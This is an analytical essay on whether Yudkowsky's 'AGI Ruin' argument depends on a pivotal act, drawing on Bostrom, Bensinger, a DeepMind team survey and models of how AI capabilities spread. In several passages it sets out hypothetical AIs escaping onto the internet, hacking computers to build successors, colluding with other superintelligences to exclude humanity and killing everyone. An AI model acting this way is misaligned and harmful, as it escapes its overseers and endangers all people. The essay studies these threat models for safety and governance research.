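# Do arguments for AI doom presuppose a pivotal act?

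## The list of lethalities and the idea of a theory of victory

In writing about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is one large, deliberate action that ends the danger of somebody building an AI that destroys humanity. The phrase usually refers to an action by a single actor, such as a company or a government, using its own very powerful AI. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned since about 2001 that machines far more intelligent than humans could wipe humanity out. The idea plays a large part in his best-known argument for expecting that outcome. Critics have answered that he assumes one way of preventing it and then shows how hard that way is.

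Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, it began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. Within three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself. This problem, now called alignment, became the institute's main work. By 2020, the leadership doubted that MIRI's research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI published several write-ups on strategy and a series of dialogues with other researchers. It now calls for a halt to AI development.

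### What is on the list

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* during that pessimistic period, on June 5, 2022. It appeared on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his earlier essays. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. A superintelligence is an AI whose abilities far exceed people's. Yudkowsky had tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone before he gave up and published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

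Yudkowsky makes three preliminary points before the 43 items, and two of them matter for reading the rest. One is that he sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some hugely useful piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't require it to have perfect values. The other is that no problem on the list is impossible to solve in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but nobody has that textbook.

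The items fall into three sections, the second of which has four parts:

| Part | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is lethal, and why nobody can settle for an easier version of it |
| B.1 | 10–15 | Training happens in safe conditions, and the AI must then behave well in dangerous ones |
| B.2 | 16–24 | Getting a chosen goal into an AI at all |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Seeing what an AI is thinking, and checking what it proposes |
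| B.4 | 34–36 | Schemes that Yudkowsky considers unworkable |
| C | 37–43 | The research field, which he considers not up to the job |

Most of this concerns why alignment is hard. The claims about how the danger could end, or could not, are fewer, and they sit mainly in Section A:

- Item 4: the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere, the algorithms keep improving, and restraint by the big actors only delays the day when weaker ones can build it.
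- Item 5: a weak, safe system is not a victory, because somebody else will later build a stronger one.
- Item 6: while few actors have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act that stops others from building an unaligned one.
- Item 7: no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous.
- Item 9: the AI that does the saving could itself kill everyone, and only a successful design keeps it from doing so.
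- Item 34: several superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.
- Item 35: playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can strike bargains by reasoning about each other's code.

Yudkowsky calls an AI "passively safe" if it is harmless because it is weak, whatever its goals. Under item 5, he says that a sponge is very passively safe, but that building one would not prevent Facebook AI Research, the rival laboratory he repeatedly uses as his example, from destroying the world six months later.

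The claims about alignment and about the endgame partly overlap. Yudkowsky returns to pivotal acts in items 11 and 30, in the technical part of the list, where he uses the size of the task to explain why training on safe examples will not be enough and why humans will not be able to check the AI's plans.

Item 3, on the other hand, is about the "first critical try". It contains no pivotal act, and Yudkowsky says practically all of the real lethality comes from it. An AI with bad goals does limited damage below a certain level of ability, and its builders can study the failure and try again, but above that level a failure kills everybody. Yudkowsky gives several examples of AIs above that level. One could design self-replicating nanomachines, get onto the internet without permission and pay an unsuspecting person to put the ingredients together. Another could break into enough computers to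 build something smarter than itself. The first time people run a system that capable, what they learned from weaker ones has to carry over.

He compares this with ordinary science, where researchers usually get as many attempts as they need. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out alignment within a hundred years. Item 4 adds a time limit. He thinks a deadline with unlimited retries, or a single try with no deadline, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and that humanity faces both a deadline and a single try.

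A company that wanted AGI only in order to sell it would face a first critical try, just as one that meant to save the world would. The argument does need a fairly sharp line between failures that people survive and failures that they don't. Many alignment researchers expect the line to be blurrier, with plenty of early evidence of misbehaviour and a number of smaller disasters before any AI could destroy the world. On their view there would be more to learn from before the critical try, though it is hard to see how there could be no critical try at all.

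### From the singleton to the pivotal act

The idea that one actor might settle the world's future with a new technology is older than the phrase "pivotal act". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone has adopted and that its followers enforce on each other. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, because there are no other states to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

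Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* dealt with how an AI project might create a singleton by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An actor with this advantage may still decline to create a singleton. Whether anyone gets the advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. In Bostrom's historical examples, leaders were ahead by somewhere between a few months and a few years. If an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than the leader's head start, the leader can finish before the runner-up has properly started. If that transition takes a decade, a lead of a few months is too short to give any project the advantage.

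The idea had sceptics from the start. Grace included a dissent by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who pointed out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Grace added that AI could come to outperform the rest of humanity combined without any group having such an advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

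A "pivotal act" is something an actor does, whereas Bostrom's two terms refer to a position and an arrangement. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary, defines the term in *Pivotal act* as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The extremely long horizon is meant to exclude work that helps only a little. Someone who wants a grant for a paper on robotic cars and unemployment, for example, can always find a chain of reasons why the paper helps a little with AI risk. The definition also excludes curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market.

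Surprisingly, Arbital counts it as a pivotal act if a limited AI scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. This doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and the copies still have to solve alignment and may fail. Arbital includes the case because the copies could do decades or centuries of unhurried research while only a short time passed for everyone else. It treats a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. Arbital's definition is therefore wider than item 6, which requires the act to prevent other people from building an unaligned AGI. The definition also doesn't require a single actor, although some later usage does. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blogger's history of these ideas, treats pivotal acts as unilateral by definition.

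Until November 2021 the definition was even wider and covered any event with enormous long-run consequences, so an AI that took over the universe and one that saved humanity were both pivotal. This made it awkward to ask what the easiest pivotal act might be, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, a colleague rewrote the entry to cover only good actions, and "existential catastrophe" became the term for the bad events. In the list, and in most discussion since, "pivotal act" has the narrower sense of an action that ends the acute risk period, when some actor could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it.

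In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong user writes that they first heard people discussing pivotal acts in 2020 and that the idea caught on quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. They suspect that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the term "pivotal act" artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to attempt heroics, which is mostly not how complex systems are made safer. On this view, the danger is replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder.

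Arbital uses a metaphor to distinguish pivotal events from merely helpful ones. Humanity keeps dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". This distinction is a sensible way to stop people from presenting small contributions as large ones, but it doesn't address cases where many small contributions, none of them pivotal, together move the odds as far as one big one would.

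### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run most AI. An AGI would build nanomachines that find and destroy these chips all over the world. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, because the nanomachines would have to operate in a hugely complicated open environment, and getting an AI to manage that safely would be needlessly difficult. He uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of how powerful a pivotal act would have to be, and of how capable an AI would have to be to carry it out.

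One can test an alignment proposal with this measure by asking how it would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky thinks many clever-sounding ideas fail this test, because it becomes clear that either the resulting system could not do anything that powerful, or a system powerful enough to do it would not be easy to align.

The example also shows how long the effect has to last. Bombing every chip factory on Earth would be drastic enough, but within a generation people would rebuild the factories or find algorithms good enough to run on old hardware, and the danger would return. Someone who expected catastrophe within two years might still call a ten-year delay pivotal, but Yudkowsky wants something that halts AGI development until people choose to resume it.

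He also chose this example because he could disown it when somebody took offence. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the range of things that people can respectably propose. His readers therefore have an upper bound on the power required, but no example of an act he actually has in mind. They have to take his word for how mild the overestimate is, which matters because item 7 is a claim about the least powerful act that would work.

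### Theories of victory

In item 42, Yudkowsky complains that there is no plan, and writes that worlds that survive have a written one. People who work on AI governance call what he finds missing a "theory of victory". They took the term from military strategy, where J. Boone Bartholomees's *Theory of Victory*, for example, appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly. For AI, a theory of victory is an account of how the period of danger ends well, and who or what ends it.

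The research group Convergence Analysis spells this out in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. It needs an endgame, meaning a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, and a strategy for reaching it. The group wants the endgame to hold for hundreds or thousands of years and to leave humanity free to change its mind about the future. The strategy has to be plausible and has to tell somebody what to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. Two of the group's candidates show how far apart such theories can be:

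- The first actor to control a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to stop anyone else from building one.
- Governments and companies favour defensive uses of AI until defence stays ahead of attack for good.

The former is very nearly Yudkowsky's pivotal act. The latter has no decisive moment in it and nobody in particular who wins.

Scientists and philosophers had a similar argument about the atomic bomb. Niels Bohr tried to persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate to avoid an arms race. Bertrand Russell, writing shortly after Hiroshima, proposed that the Americans use their temporary superiority to insist that every country unwilling to join them in a close alliance disarm, and he added that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". Neither man got his way, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Several nuclear powers came to deter one another.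 *AI governance needs a theory of victory* does not accept this deterrence as security, because it depends on those powers behaving rationally.

If the pivotal act is one theory of victory among several, then showing that it is very hard does not by itself show that humanity is doomed. It might show only that the pivotal act is a bad plan. Yudkowsky would answer that items 4 to 7 rule out the other theories, and that most of the remaining difficulties would exist without a pivotal act. So the question is which difficulties on his list depend on somebody having to perform one, and what happens to them if the danger ends through an enforced international halt, defence by many AI systems, or the gradual hardening of the world against attack. Another theory of victory may remove a difficulty, weaken it, or move it elsewhere. For example, a treaty might have to hold for a century, instead of an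 AI having to work the first time.

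## What the argument for a pivotal act claims, premise by premise

Yudkowsky wrote items 4 to 7 of his list as separate points, but together they form one argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. About two years after the leading actor can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others can too, and the job takes less and less computing power as time goes on (item 4).
2. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone the day when a weaker actor builds one (item 4).
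3. Building a system too weak to be dangerous does nothing to stop that weaker actor (item 5).
4. So somebody has to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, and has to do it while only one or a few actors have the technology (item 6).
5. People can't do this with their present abilities, because their rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are (item 7).
6. An AI weak enough to be harmless can't do it either (item 7).
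7. So whoever has a powerful AGI first must use it for one very large task that stops the rest, and must align it well enough that people survive the attempt (item 6).

The conclusion contains a good deal more than the claim that somebody has to stop the others. By the end, there is also a single task, a particular group that performs it, and a powerful AI that the group performs it with. The phrase "pivotal act" bundles at least five claims:

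| Claim | Support in Yudkowsky's list |
|---|---|
| A. The acute risk period has to end | Items 4 and 5: other actors catch up, and a safe, weak system doesn't stop them |
| B. It has to end by a deadline | Item 4: the two-year gap; item 6: the need to act while few have AGI |
| C. One discrete event ends it | Item 6: the wording, with almost no argument |
| D. One actor brings that event about | Item 6: the wording, and only loosely |
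| E. That actor needs a powerful AGI | Item 7: people can't do it unaided, and weak AI can't do it either |

Yudkowsky argues at some length that the danger has to end and that there is a deadline. He says much less about why a single event has to end it. In item 6 he writes that the AI must be able to do "some single very large thing", and in item 7 that preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power. But people could spread that power over many actions, and he doesn't explain why that wouldn't work. He gives even less support for the claim that a single actor has to do it. He describes what "they" must do while "few or one" actors have AGI, which would allow three companies to act together.

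He gives a real argument for needing a powerful AGI, but it depends on the other actors resisting attempts to stop them. If most of them would rather stop, stopping them takes far less power, and people might manage it without an AGI that can do things they can't.

### Why a deadline is not enough

Suppose a town needs a flood wall before the spring thaw. That alone doesn't mean that one builder has to put it up in a single day, or that the builder needs a machine nobody has invented yet. That might be true if the river were rising fast enough and the neighbours refused to help, but the claim would need evidence about the river and the neighbours.

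Similarly, claims A and B do not entail C, D or E. Each of the last three can also be true without the other two. Twenty governments could close their largest data centres on the same day, which would be one event with many actors and no AGI. One government could spend ten years pressing the others to comply. Thousands of firms could use powerful AIs to repair their own software, with no decisive moment. Even Arbital lists a potential pivotal act that needs no AGI, which is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive today.

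None of these examples shows that the plan would work. A very short deadline would count against most of the plans, since governments rarely negotiate anything important in six months. So the length of the deadline, which depends on how fast the technology spreads, largely determines how plausible the other claims are.

### The exception in item 4

Yudkowsky mentions a way out that doesn't require AI. He grants that restraint would do more than buy time if progress in both computer hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

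This condition is extremely demanding. Software progress includes any clever idea that a graduate student writes down, so stopping it would take more than guarding chip factories. Yudkowsky clearly didn't expect the condition to be met when he wrote the list, but he treated it as an unlikely way out rather than an impossible one.

In April 2026, a LessWrong user called lc reviewed the whole list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, calling item 4 "probably wrong" and citing Yudkowsky's own latest book, written with Nate Soares, as evidence. The computing power needed to train the leading models has grown exponentially since 2022, and making and running them takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. lc concludes that existing governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious about it, even if algorithms kept improving. A commenter replied that this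 misreads item 4, since Yudkowsky had already granted that powerful actors could cause a delay but denied that the delay could last, because eventually someone in a small country would have enough chips.

The commenter reads the text better, but lc's point still matters because a delay can be enough if people have a use for it. In the thread under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a defender of the term gives the example of a plan that succeeds as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. A six-year delay is enough for people with such a plan, but others need a delay that lasts as long as the work takes. The post's author had met people who called a delay of a few years pivotal but had no second step in mind, and who reacted with something like "oh" when they heard they needed one.

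### Bensinger's version for Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the argument for AGI ruin, with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, then on MIRI's staff, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He warned that people's actual reasons for expecting ruin don't form a neat deductive argument, and that his colleagues had not endorsed his version.

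The argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. In short, the premises are:

1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, once they understand their situation, provided they don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, they won't value it.
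3. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or in global coordination, developers will soon make such systems capable enough to do it.
4. If breakthroughs of either kind are very unlikely to come before the invention of STEM-level AGI, then the first three premises make it very likely that an early one kills everybody.
5. Breakthroughs of either kind are very unlikely to come by then.

A pivotal act appears only when Bensinger splits the third premise into parts. Premise 3a is that some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems. Premise 3b is that if some can, many will be able to, probably within months or a few years. He makes an exception for what he calls "defeaters" and names two: a pivotal act carried out with an AGI, and "a sufficiently heavy-duty globally enforced ban". Premise 3c is that if many developers can build such systems, some will, with the same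 exceptions.

In this version, a pivotal act and a ban are both ways to avoid the predicted outcome. Bensinger also believes that early AGIs will be capable enough to perform pivotal acts, but he leaves this out of the premises because it is "cause for hope". He sees the urgent task as finding a way to pause AI development, either before STEM-level AGI exists or before it spreads. He thinks a pivotal act would be enough, as would another way of pausing for as long as the researchers need. Pivotal acts do come up in premises 1c and 2d, which concern how hard it is to build an AI that could safely perform one.

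Proving that pivotal acts are impossible would therefore strengthen Bensinger's argument, because it would rule out one way of avoiding disaster. Nor would it refute the argument to show that a ban would work just as well, unless a ban was reasonably likely. Bensinger also mentions a simpler argument that doesn't assume the AI is misaligned, which is that if the power to destroy the world spreads to everyone, somebody will eventually use it on purpose.

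The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, which Bensinger calls "Inadequacy" and which is also one of the least defended. He says that MIRI has not written a central argument for it because MIRI is more interested in changing the situation than in describing it. He himself only weakly predicts that there will be no breakthroughs of either kind. He adds that the premise is stronger than he needs, because even a breakthrough might not be enough.

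Bensinger has an unusually low opinion of how sanely governments behave, but he thinks his pessimism about their response may come mainly from expecting AI to improve in sudden, rapid jumps. Someone who expects slower progress therefore has a reason to doubt the fifth premise, inadequacy, without thinking any better of governments.

The argument also depends on what "breakthrough" means. Suppose better security, better monitoring and a few modest treaties together prevent a catastrophe, though no single discovery or agreement stands out. Then the fifth premise would be true and the conclusion false, so the fourth premise would be false. Bensinger considers the fourth premise fairly obvious, and it is if "breakthrough" covers anything that would be enough to save us. But under that definition, he has to rule out a slow accumulation of small measures as well to defend the fifth premise.

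Bensinger dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build one within a year. The danger he describes covers the five years after that. If governments panicked at the first working system and agreed on a ban, it would come too late to count against the fifth premise, although it might still save people.

### What eight DeepMind researchers accepted

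Some researchers who know Yudkowsky's argument well accept some of its premises and reject the rest. In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each item on his list from "agree" to "disagree" and added anonymous comments. They published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Some rated Yudkowsky's own text and others rated one- or two-sentence summaries, though all eight had read the original at some point.

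Item 6 was among the four items they rejected most. In their joint summary, they agreed that it is necessary to end the acute risk period, but objected to the assumption that "a discrete unilateral action by a small number of actors" would end it. They therefore accepted claim A and rejected C and D. Items 4, 5, 7 and 9 were among those that divided them most.

The comments on item 6 differ in what they reject:

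- One person mostly agreed, but thought that "act" suggested a single fast move, when an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough.
- Another thought that somebody had to end the acute risk period, but that humans could do it instead of an AGI.
- A third strongly disagreed, and suggested using an AGI to explain the risks of misalignment or to get people to adopt stronger restrictions. This person thought the idea of a tiny group saving the world was close to backwards. It is more likely that a tiny group will want to build a dangerous AGI and that most of the world would support not building it.

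Much of the disagreement over the other items depends on whether the world can cooperate. One respondent accepts item 5, that weak systems are not enough, assuming item 4 is right that the world can't agree to hold back. Another accepts item 9, that an AI able to perform the pivotal act would be dangerous, if item 5 is right. If the world can cooperate, both have less reason to accept these later items. One respondent thought cooperation between Western laboratories might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time.

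On item 7, one person agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts if the act must prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Weaker tools might meet a milder standard. The team's main cruxes include how powerful a system or plan needs to be to save the world, and whether cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to bring it about.

Not every respondent who rejected the pivotal act was reassured about the rest of the argument. One who mostly disagreed with item 9 still expected people to run AGIs on non-pivotal tasks that were unsafe. Respondents who commented on item 3, about the first critical try, mostly agreed with it, though some complained that Yudkowsky's framing was misleading.

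The ratings come from eight people on one team, at a company that builds the technology, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. They are also hard to interpret. The DeepMind team noted that people often agreed with a statement while doubting that it mattered much for the risk, and that it would have been better to score agreement and importance separately. The written comments are more useful, because they show exactly which claims people rejected.

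Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, later said she expected the overall pattern still to hold for the team, possibly with some movement towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had also become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation after a year of progress on governance in which many people acknowledged the risks. She had hoped other groups would run the survey too, but as far as she could tell, none had.

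### Whether the term was ever that narrow

Defenders of the pivotal act can reply to the DeepMind team that the term never meant a lone hero with a superweapon. Critics do have something like that in mind. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes the view he opposes as the belief that the only or best way to reduce the risk is for one team to use safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. His main objections concern what such plans do to the groups that adopt them.

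Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take "pivotal act" to mean a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world", when the term means something more specific and arguably quite different. He includes a section on a pivotal act "without a monolithic control structure".

MIRI also said that there are other paths to good outcomes. In a footnote quoted in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a reader's published questions to the institute, MIRI described these paths as less probable, but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

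The defender in the thread on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* takes a middle position. They think a variety of deliberate actions could stop AGI from destroying the world, but they deny that a smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without any major deliberate action. The post's author moves further towards the critics. They think the useful part of the idea is that people must actually get out of the acute risk period, and that many vague plans that sound helpful don't achieve this even when combined. They find it plausible that the all-or-nothing part is unnecessary.

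The critic in that thread agreed that it is worth asking what safe state a plan is supposed to end in. The critic and the defender disagreed about whether many small changes can add up to such a state. The critic compared the problem to keeping a nuclear power plant safe. A SWAT team that stormed the Chernobyl control room at the right moment could have prevented the disaster, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep failures from spreading. The defender answered that a general rule about complex systems is very weak evidence about AGI, which is a new kind of event with its own causes.

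The defenders have a point about the term's history, since not everyone who uses it is committed to a single actor. Bensinger wrote under one of Critch's posts that if a process turns out to be the option most likely to succeed, "we should obviously go with a process". But the broad meaning makes the claim much weaker. If any combination of actions that ends the danger counts as a pivotal act, then of course humanity needs one, but it no longer follows that an AI has to be powerful enough to burn all the GPUs. Yudkowsky needs the narrower claims in items 6 and 7 to reach that conclusion. lc similarly complains that the framing leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help.

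### Removed, weakened or relocated

Each difficulty on Yudkowsky's list can get one of three verdicts under a different theory of victory.

A difficulty is **removed** if it disappears and nothing equally hard replaces it. For example, if companies protect themselves by repairing their software, nobody has to make GPU-burning nanomachines safe.

**Weakened** means the difficulty remains but shrinks. If the leading laboratories agree to wait five years, researchers get up to five more years to work on alignment, but they still have a deadline and only one try at the first dangerous system.

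**Relocated** means that an equally hard requirement appears somewhere else. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests an "AI immune system" as one outcome that many institutions could work towards. The internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices would send electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten all the software, in which case the plan would still need a powerful AI. He also asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. The plan avoids having to align an AI to burn GPUs, but it requires setting up an authority that can disable any computer on Earth and trusting it not to abuse that power. If that turned out to be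 easier than aligning the AI, the right verdict would be "weakened".

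## How the spread of the technology sets a deadline

Yudkowsky estimates that five more actors will be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can, but he gives no calculation. The process he has in mind is simple enough to quantify, and since 2022 several groups have measured how quickly weaker AI developers catch up with stronger ones.

### How a fixed capability gets cheaper

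Suppose the first AI that could destroy the world costs $10 billion to train, which only a handful of companies and governments can afford. Over the next year, chip makers release chips that do more calculations per dollar, and researchers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Hardly any of these people want to build a dangerous AI, but in trying to sell chips, publish papers or save their employers money, they lower its price and more actors can afford it. The price keeps falling even if the leading developer decides not to build it.

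As a formula:

> cost after t years = C / g^t

Here C is the initial cost and g is the yearly gain, the factor by which the cost of the same capability falls each year. g is the gain from hardware multiplied by the gain from algorithms.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects estimates of progress in both chips and algorithms. The number of calculations per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a 1.41-fold gain each year. The computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.52-fold gain each year. Together, these gains make the same capability 3.56 times cheaper each year.

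These rates are several years old, and the second comes from image recognition, not the large language models that people worry about now. Still, they fit the few actual prices that Pilz and colleagues report. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of 3.8 each year. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of 3.2 each year.

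Applied to the imaginary $10 billion system, the rates give these costs:

| Years after the first system | Both trends continue | Hardware frozen, algorithms still improving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $790 million | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | $17 million | $98 million |
| 10 | $30,000 | $970,000 |

If chips and algorithms both keep improving, the price drops to $10 million after about five and a half years. That would take only two years longer if chips stopped improving, but twenty years in total if algorithms did.

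Chip factories are few and easy to find, but controlling them would be a limited way to slow the spread, because at these rates algorithms account for most of the fall in cost. This is also why Yudkowsky's exception in item 4 requires a halt to progress in both hardware and algorithms. The calculation probably understates the effect of a hardware freeze, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, and with a fixed supply of chips they would find fewer improvements.

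Training cost isn't the only barrier. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run is a difficult engineering job, so an actor with enough chips may still fail for lack of skilled people. But people can get a powerful AI without training one if a thief steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the developer publishes them. They then only have to pay to run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

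### The leader gains too

An improvement that lets a small company train last year's best model for less money also lets the leader train a better one for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. In their example, a large investor is the first to reach some capability, a medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the investor and the company have much stronger systems.

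So the leader can stay ahead while the capability spreads, and in practice leaders have often done better than the simple model predicts. They have increased their spending faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. They also keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

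This secrecy has continued. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Chips are also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A country with few chips gains less from each new algorithm than a country with many.

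Whether any of this helps depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so followers have caught up and a better digit reader is worth very little. Destroying the world also has a ceiling. Once an AI can kill everybody, a stronger one can't do more damage, so the sixth actor to build such an AI is about as dangerous as the first.

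The leader's stronger AI therefore helps only if it can protect people from the weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this in cybersecurity, where the better model may find and fix vulnerabilities first. They are much less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also mention a problem that matters more to Yudkowsky, which is that the leader can't safely use the strongest models for defence if they are hard to control. Leaving such a model switched off is responsible, but other developers keep gaining the ability to build one, and they catch up faster if the leader slows down to work on safety.

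So Pilz and colleagues largely agree with item 4 about the direction of events. They add that some time passes between the leader discovering a dangerous capability and careless or malicious actors getting it, and that governments should use this time to prepare. A pivotal act would have to happen in the same period.

### Adding up the risk

A toy model shows what the spread does to humanity's chances. It comes from no published source, and its inputs are guesses chosen for illustration:

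> yearly hazard = N × p × q
>
> chance of survival = exp(−total hazard so far)

N is the number of actors able to build a world-destroying AI, p is the yearly chance that any one of them releases it, and q is the chance that the AI succeeds despite existing defences. The total hazard is the sum of the yearly hazards. The chance of survival falls exponentially as the total hazard grows, because humanity has to survive each year to face the next. A total hazard of 0.05 means a 95 percent chance of survival, 1 means 37 percent, and 3 means 5 percent.

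Using item 4's figures, suppose N rises evenly from one to six in two years, and let p be 5 percent and q be 1 (no defence at all). There are 3.5 capable actors on average, so the total hazard over the two years is 3.5 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the chance of survival is about 70 percent. If N then stays at six, the chance of survival drops to 29 percent five years from the start and 6 percent ten years from the start.

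These odds are bad even though none of the six actors is especially reckless. Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives a stronger forecast, that humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of the invention of AI that can do science as well as people. He thinks this could plausibly happen within three months. If "very likely" means 90 percent, the total hazard over the five years must be about 2.3. With item 4's six actors and no defences, that requires a p of only 9 percent. Bensinger attributes much of the technical and political difficulty to this time pressure, and says that with decades instead of months or years, people could try things, fail and build political support.

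Now let N and q both change. Start with a hazard of 5 percent a year and keep p constant:

| Number of capable actors (N) | Chance that an attack succeeds (q) | Yearly hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | Halves every year | Falls by 29% a year | 87%, for ever |
| Doubles every year | Halves every year | Stays at 5% | 8% after 50 years |
| Doubles every year | Halves every two years | Rises by 41% a year | 1% after ten years |

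In the top row, the number of actors who could destroy the world grows without limit and nobody ever stops them, yet humanity has an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, because the yearly hazard shrinks so fast that its sum never exceeds 0.144. In the middle row, defences improve as quickly as in the top row, but the number of actors grows at the same rate, so the hazard stays at 5 percent a year and everyone is eventually killed.

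Long-run survival therefore depends on the total hazard staying finite. A pivotal act achieves this by cutting the yearly hazard to zero at one moment. A steady decline also achieves it if the decline never stops and is fast enough. A hazard that starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year still gives only a 62 percent chance of long-run survival. Treaties could contribute by capping N and better defences by lowering q, and neither has to be enough on its own.

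A pivotal act also has to last. If it left a risk of even 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be 37 percent.

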